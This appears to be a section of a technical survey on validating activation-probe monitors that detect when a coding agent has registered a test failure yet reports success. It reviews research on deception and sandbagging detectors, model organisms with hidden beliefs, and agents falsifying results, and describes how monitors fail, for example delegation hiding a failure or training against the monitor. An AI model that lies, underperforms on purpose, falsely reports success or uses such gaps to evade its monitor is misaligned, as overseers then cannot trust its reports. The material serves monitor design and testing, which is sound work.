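A detector can also learn to fire for the right event at the wrong time. The test rule gives the same verdict wherever f occurs between the latest pass and the report, so a detector trained on those verdicts could fire just before each false report instead of when the agent registers the failure. Suppose the agent registers a failure at step 2, the detector fires at step 19, and the agent discloses the failure at step 21. If a new rule requires disclosure within five steps, the agent has broken it, but the monitor reports that the agent complied because the detector fired only two steps before the disclosure.

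An even simpler shortcut is to never report a feature. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that a system can satisfy any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. If all the training runs comply with the looser version of the test rule, a detector that never reports f gets every verdict right.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study how to find such faults before training. They assume that each learned concept stands for exactly one real concept. They prove that the rules can then fix the concepts' meanings only if exchanging any two concepts breaks a rule, but that this condition is not sufficient. For example, suppose the only permitted sequences are "a then b", "b then c" and "c then a". Exchanging a and b turns "a then b"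 into "b then a", which is forbidden, and the other two exchanges also produce forbidden sequences. But replacing a with b, b with c and c with a produces the same three permitted sequences, so the rules do not fix the meanings.

Deciding whether a set of rules has any shortcut is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But event alphabets are usually small. Five learned events have only 120 possible relabellings, and a program can try each one on every short trace. If a wrong relabelling passes this check, the team can add a rule that excludes it or label some events by hand. The check doesn't detect shifts in time, which can only be found by comparison with labelled steps.

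Newer methods apply the same kind of training to temporal logic. An earlier approach turned the formula into an automaton to supervise the network. *T-ILR* (2025) instead gives the formula degrees of truth, so that ordinary neural-network training can adjust the detectors directly. *Time to Reason* (2026) extends this fuzzy approach to larger problems. Neither technique distinguishes f from w under a rule that treats them alike. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* observes that softening the logic usually preserves the unintended optima too.

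GAVEL avoids the problem by training its detectors on labelled events. PrefixGuard is more exposed to it because it learns its events from the outcomes of runs. For example, its event e5 mixed rebooting a phone with checking it.

### Labels that nobody can verify

Testers can read a model's output but cannot directly observe whether the model registered it. This problem is most serious for deception, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed for a fair test.

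A model that gives a false answer may not be lying. If training has taught it to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, it may simply be reacting to the name. It may also be playing a part. When a prompt made Gemini 2.5 Pro a guard hiding a security incident from the president, it wrote stage directions describing its own posture and voice, as if for a story. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop this false claim, which it may have treated as true.

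In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build better test cases. They examined seven families of model organisms (models deliberately given a fault) and found little evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 organisms whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. One writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but when she asks what her gender is, it says it does not know.

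When prompts told ordinary models to lie, three detectors that read activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained organisms, two of them fell to 0.52 and 0.50, no better than guessing, and the third fell to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82. The comparison favours that model, because Cooney and colleagues counted a belief as verified only if it appeared in the reasoning. They also point out that showing a model holds a hidden belief requires detecting that belief, so a test set can contain only lies that are detectable in some way. Labels based on reasoning also leave out any lie that the model never writes about.

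*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports much better results for probes. After each answer, the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully, and the probes were applied to its activations on that question, with the written reasoning removed. Across eight model organisms with hidden goals, four types of probe had median AUCs of 0.89 to 0.91. All four did worst on a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64. The model's own answer to the question also had a median AUC of 0.91, which suggests that most of these organisms did little to hide their untruthful answers when asked. The difficult case is a model that also lies in reply to the question.

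Some errors come from using a detector to look for something it was not built to find. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that knows its statement is false with one that believes it, and the probes miss the second. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) says that earlier benchmarks often confused lying with not knowing the answer. Similarly, an agent that misreads a failing test as a pass has not registered a failure. The detector for f is therefore correct not to fire, but labels based only on the test output would count this as a miss.

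The definition of "registers" used so far refers to the pattern the detector was built to recognise, so it can't supply independent test labels. One practical substitute is to copy the run just after the test output and ask the copy whether the latest tests passed, while the original run continues without the question.

| Output shows a failure | Copy says the tests failed | Use of the example |
|---|---|---|
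| yes | yes | positive |
| yes | no | separate group, probably not registered |
| no | yes | a person checks it |
| no | no | negative |

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) used a similar filter for spam detection, testing its probes only on emails that the model classified correctly. Questioning the copy may lead it to examine output that the original run passed over. Some examples will therefore be wrongly labelled positive, and the measured recall will be somewhat too low.

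### Examples written by another model or on request

Rare behaviour is hard to collect, so researchers often instruct a model to produce it or use text from a different model. Either choice can change what the detector learns. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated deceptive responses that an instruction had asked for from those that the model produced unprompted. The detectors had AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on the first kind. On unprompted deception they did much worse:

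| Training text for the detector | AUC, 8-billion-parameter model | AUC, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own responses | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| a fixed dataset | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Training on the model's own text helped, especially for the larger model, but most of the gap remained. Whether someone had asked for the deception mattered more than who wrote the text.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were nearly perfect on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception, and those meant to identify the type of deception did no better than chance. A few spontaneous examples may therefore be more useful for training than many prompted ones.

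A probe trained on a weaker model's text may learn to detect that model's lower ability instead of the intended behaviour. To detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained probes on transcripts from Llama-3.1-8B. The paper acknowledges that this model's honest attempts may also look like underperformance compared with those of the stronger models being tested.

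A probe can also read the wrong model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the logs of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained its probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsified results had an AUC of 0.979, but GLM's activations show how GLM responds to the log, not what happened inside Gemini. The labels came from a judge's reading of the agents' behaviour. Despite the high AUC, the probe missed many more falsified runs at stricter thresholds. It found 56.8% of them when the threshold allowed 2% of neutral turns to trigger it, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%.

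Small amounts of model-written text can still help. Tyagi and Heimersheim started with between one and ten real spam emails and had GPT-4o-mini write more. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised recall by about 10 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate, roughly as much as doubling it with real emails. Increasing the number ten- or twentyfold with generated emails made the probes worse, apparently because they learned GPT-4o-mini's style. Adding many real negative examples also raised recall, by about 9 points for spam and 3 for dishonesty, although recall on a different spam dataset fell by about 3 points.

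Event f is easier than deception in this respect, because an engineer can plant faults in the program without asking the agent for anything. Testers should still report results separately for each source of text, because a large gap between natural and requested examples is the main symptom of this failure. They should also compare results by prompt length, because the Gemini probes that worked on short prompts missed most attacks in long ones.

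### Updates that move the features

Companies change models after release, but a probe's weights stay the same. To measure how this affects probes, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that look unsafe but are not. Duan then ran each probe, without retraining, on the activations of updated versions of its model.

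The two main kinds of update were quantization and LoRA fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it trains only small additions to the weights, and QLoRA applies it to a quantized model. In the table, a large drop means that the AUC fell by at least 0.05.

| Update | Probe tests | Large drop | AUC below 0.70 |
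|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate from the model | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes on safe and unsafe requests. Performance at strict thresholds also fell more than the change in AUC suggested. For high-stakes situations, median AUC fell by only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

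Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the features had usually moved rather than disappeared. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, saw something similar during the original training of two small models. Certain lasting SAE features responded to largely the same text from early on, while their directions kept changing.

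Fine-tuning can change a model's activations so that an old probe no longer detects failures. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with registered failures near (2, 0) and passes near (0, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) scores them about 2 and 0. After fine-tuning, failures lie near (0, 2), so the probe scores both groups about 0. If a program swaps the two numbers first, the old probe works again. The program can learn this swap by comparing the old and new models' activations on the same texts, without labels showing which texts contain failures.

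Duan used this kind of realignment on 216 combinations of probe and update, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70, but the results were often much better. For personal information, the AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Corrections learned from mismatched pairs of activations failed, as they should.

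The company can make this repair only if it has kept the old model, or the old model's activations on a fixed set of texts. It should also recalibrate the threshold on new compliant runs, because restoring the AUC does not restore the false-alarm rate. The company must retest the monitor after any fine-tuning before relying on it again, but quantization requires only a quick check.

Training a model against its own monitor can make the monitor unreliable, because the training rewards the model for not triggering alarms, whether or not its behaviour has improved.

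### Evidence lost before the verdict

Even perfect detectors can't help if the event mapping discards something that the verdict depends on. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured this kind of loss for language models that judge records of agents' runs. They used four benchmarks, seven models and four ways of judging, and changed only how much of each run the judge could see:

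- **Combined actions.** A single higher-level action replaces several tool calls.
- **Delegation.** The judge sees a task passed to another agent and the result, but none of the work in between.
- **Compaction.** A marker replaces an earlier part of the run.

Among judgments that were correct on the full record, 31.0% failed with combined actions, 30.9% with delegation and 20.3% with compaction. A failure was either a wrong verdict or no usable verdict. The way of judging strongly affected which of the two occurred. These are the figures for combined actions:

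| Way of judging | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Cite the evidence first | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Cite the evidence, then review the judgment | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Direct judging had the fewest failures but the most wrong verdicts. When a verdict is missing, the operator at least knows to look at the full record.

Restoring the hidden material corrected 85.5% of the failures. Some of this effect was probably due to unstable judgments, because in a follow-up with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same reduced evidence corrected between 22.5% and 33.1% of failures. Restoring only the order and names of actions corrected 34% to 54%, and restoring everything corrected 74% to 83%. On ATBench, a safety benchmark, balanced accuracy was mostly below 66% even with the full record, so some of the judgments counted as correct may have been right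 by chance.

The judges in this study read text, not activations, but delegation can hide event f from a detector in the same way. Suppose the coding agent hands its tests to a second agent, which sees a failure and replies only "tests done". The first agent's input never mentions the failure, so its detector does not fire and the monitor allows the report. To cover this case, the monitor would also have to read the second agent's activations and include the events detected there.

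An engineer can look for such losses without running any detector. A person labels the events and the correct verdict in a set of runs, and the engineer looks for runs with identical event traces but different verdicts. Ferrando's result on identical observations implies that no monitor that reads only those traces can give the correct verdict for all of these runs, so the alphabet needs another event or the steps need to be finer. The mapping should also emit an "unknown" event when output is missing, so that the monitor does not treat a gap as a clean result.

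### Changing a signal and watching the behaviour

The tests above show what a detector responds to. To check whether the model itself uses the signal, the engineer can run a causal test. For event f, the engineer could add the probe's direction to the activations after a genuine pass and see whether the agent goes back to look for a fault. Removing the direction after a swallowed error should make the agent report success more often.

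The result needs to be compared with the effect of adding random directions at the same strength, because any large change can disrupt a model. Suppose the agent reports success after 90% of genuine passes, and adding the probe's direction lowers this to 40%. If random directions lower it only to 88%, the probe's direction has a specific effect, but if they lower it to 45%, most of the drop comes from general disruption.

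*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) compared candidate directions with random ones. It used pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions, and moved part of the activations from one recording to the other. One candidate set of directions had more effect than all 20 random sets in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. In the weakest combination, it had more effect than only 2 of the 20.

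A negative result also needs a check that the method can change the model's behaviour. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* found that a model did not use an intermediate value that was readable in its activations. As a check, the paper replaced the answer itself in the same way, which worked with a score of 0.90. At an earlier stage of the computation, the same check scored only 0.33, and the paper calls its tests there weak.

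Testing one feature at a time can miss effects that several features produce together. Stecher and colleagues identified 51 features that had stayed stable through most of a small model's training. Tested one at a time, they looked no more important than other features. Removing all 51 at once increased the model's prediction error by 0.90 nats, while removing 52 narrower features had no measurable effect. In a larger model the gap was smaller, with an increase of 0.52 nats for the stable features and 0.24 for the narrower ones.

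How well a direction changes a model's behaviour and how well it detects an event are separate properties. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, directions from instructed deception were generally better at changing the model's behaviour, but probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better. A successful intervention therefore does not prove that a detector will find the event in natural runs. It also does not prove that the direction represents "failing test", since a direction for general caution might also stop the agent from reporting success.

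Without an intervention, it is hard to tell whether a feature causes a failure or results from it. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) found an SAE feature in a robot's network for which 29 of the 30 strongest activations came from failed attempts. The feature was highly active while the robot stood almost still beside its target, so it may reflect a failure that had already begun. Rogers and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe what such features respond to, then tested the descriptions on new clips. The average AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions among features, but one description scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Descriptions that a decoder generates from activations need the same kind of check because they can contain made-up details.

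A signal that reliably accompanies registered failures can supply the event for a monitor of f, even if the model doesn't use the signal. But a signal the model doesn't use may be more likely to come from a correlate, so a failed intervention is a good reason to repeat the matched-pair test with new material.

### An acceptance checklist for event f

The figures here are reasonable starting points, and a higher-risk use would need stricter ones.

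1. **Matched pairs.** The detector is right about both members of at least 59 pairs that differ only in the result of the latest test, with no errors. As with 59 calibration runs, this supports a 5% limit at 95% confidence if the pairs are a random sample.
2. **Events and timing.** On runs with step-by-step labels, f occurs at the right step. The monitor also gives correct verdicts on a rule that played no part in training, such as disclosure within five steps.
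3. **Labels.** Positive examples come from runs in which the output shows a failure and a copy of the agent says so when asked. Results for the other groups appear separately.
4. **Source of the runs.** The deployed agent produced the test runs in normal work with planted faults. They include long outputs and at least one testing tool that was absent from the training data.
5. **Recall at the real threshold.** The engineer measures recall with the threshold that the monitor will use, at no more than 1% false alarms per run. A high AUC is not enough.
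6. **Missing evidence.** Cut-off output, delegated tests and compacted histories produce "unknown" instead of silence, and no group of runs with the same event trace contains both verdicts.
7. **Intervention.** Adding the probe's direction changes the agent's reports more than random directions do. If it does not, the engineer repeats the first test with new pairs.
8. **Updates.** The team stores the old model's activations on a fixed set of texts. After any fine-tuning, it realigns or retrains the probe, recalibrates the threshold and repeats the first six checks.
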